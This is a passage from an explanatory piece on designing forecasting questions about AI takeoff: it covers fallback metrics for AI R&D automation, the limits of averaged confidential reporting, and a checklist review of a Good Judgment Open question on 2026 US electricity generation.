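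But METR depends on companies for its data, and a company in the middle of a takeoff might stop sharing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other metrics that a fallback could use, including how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it uses its computing power, and what share of its research spending goes to capital. Outsiders could estimate headcount and computing use from public sources. No single metric is enough, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. For example, headcount could fall because a company ran short of money, and capital's share of research spending could rise because chips became more expensive.

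They also suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, possibly for publication as industry-wide totals. That would protect trade secrets, but an average could hide the event the question is about. If one of five companies progressed five times as fast as before and the other four progressed twice as fast, the average would be only 2.6. A better fallback would be a panel that could see the confidential figures and announce only whether any company had passed the threshold.

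### Reviewing someone else's question

The table applies a short checklist to Good Judgment Open's question on US electricity generation in 2026.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the question identify one quantity, down to the table and row? | Yes. It uses generation by all sectors, so nobody can confuse it with the power-sector total, which is about 3% lower. |
| Does every possible result have an answer? | Yes. The lowest and highest ranges are open-ended. |
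| Does it specify which release settles it? | No. |
| Does it have a substitute source and an annulment rule? | No. It has neither. |
| Is the threshold well beyond ordinary errors and fluctuations? | No. The ranges are 100 TWh wide, and the EIA's forecast for the power sector rose by about 80 TWh between January and November. |
| Would the main views give clearly different forecasts? | No. All three are compatible with ordinary growth in 2026. |
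| Would the same event also decide other questions in the set? | Yes, if the set includes other questions on US power demand. One hot summer could move them all. |

Failing the sixth check matters only to someone who wants to learn about takeoff. The missing release date is a more serious flaw because the EIA revises its figures. Its total for 2024 was 4,304 TWh when the question opened and is now 4,309 TWh. Its November forecast for 2026 is 4,539 TWh, only 11 TWh below the top of the range that forecasters thought most likely in March. If the 2026 total comes out close to that forecast, a revision about twice as large as the one for 2024 could change the answer.
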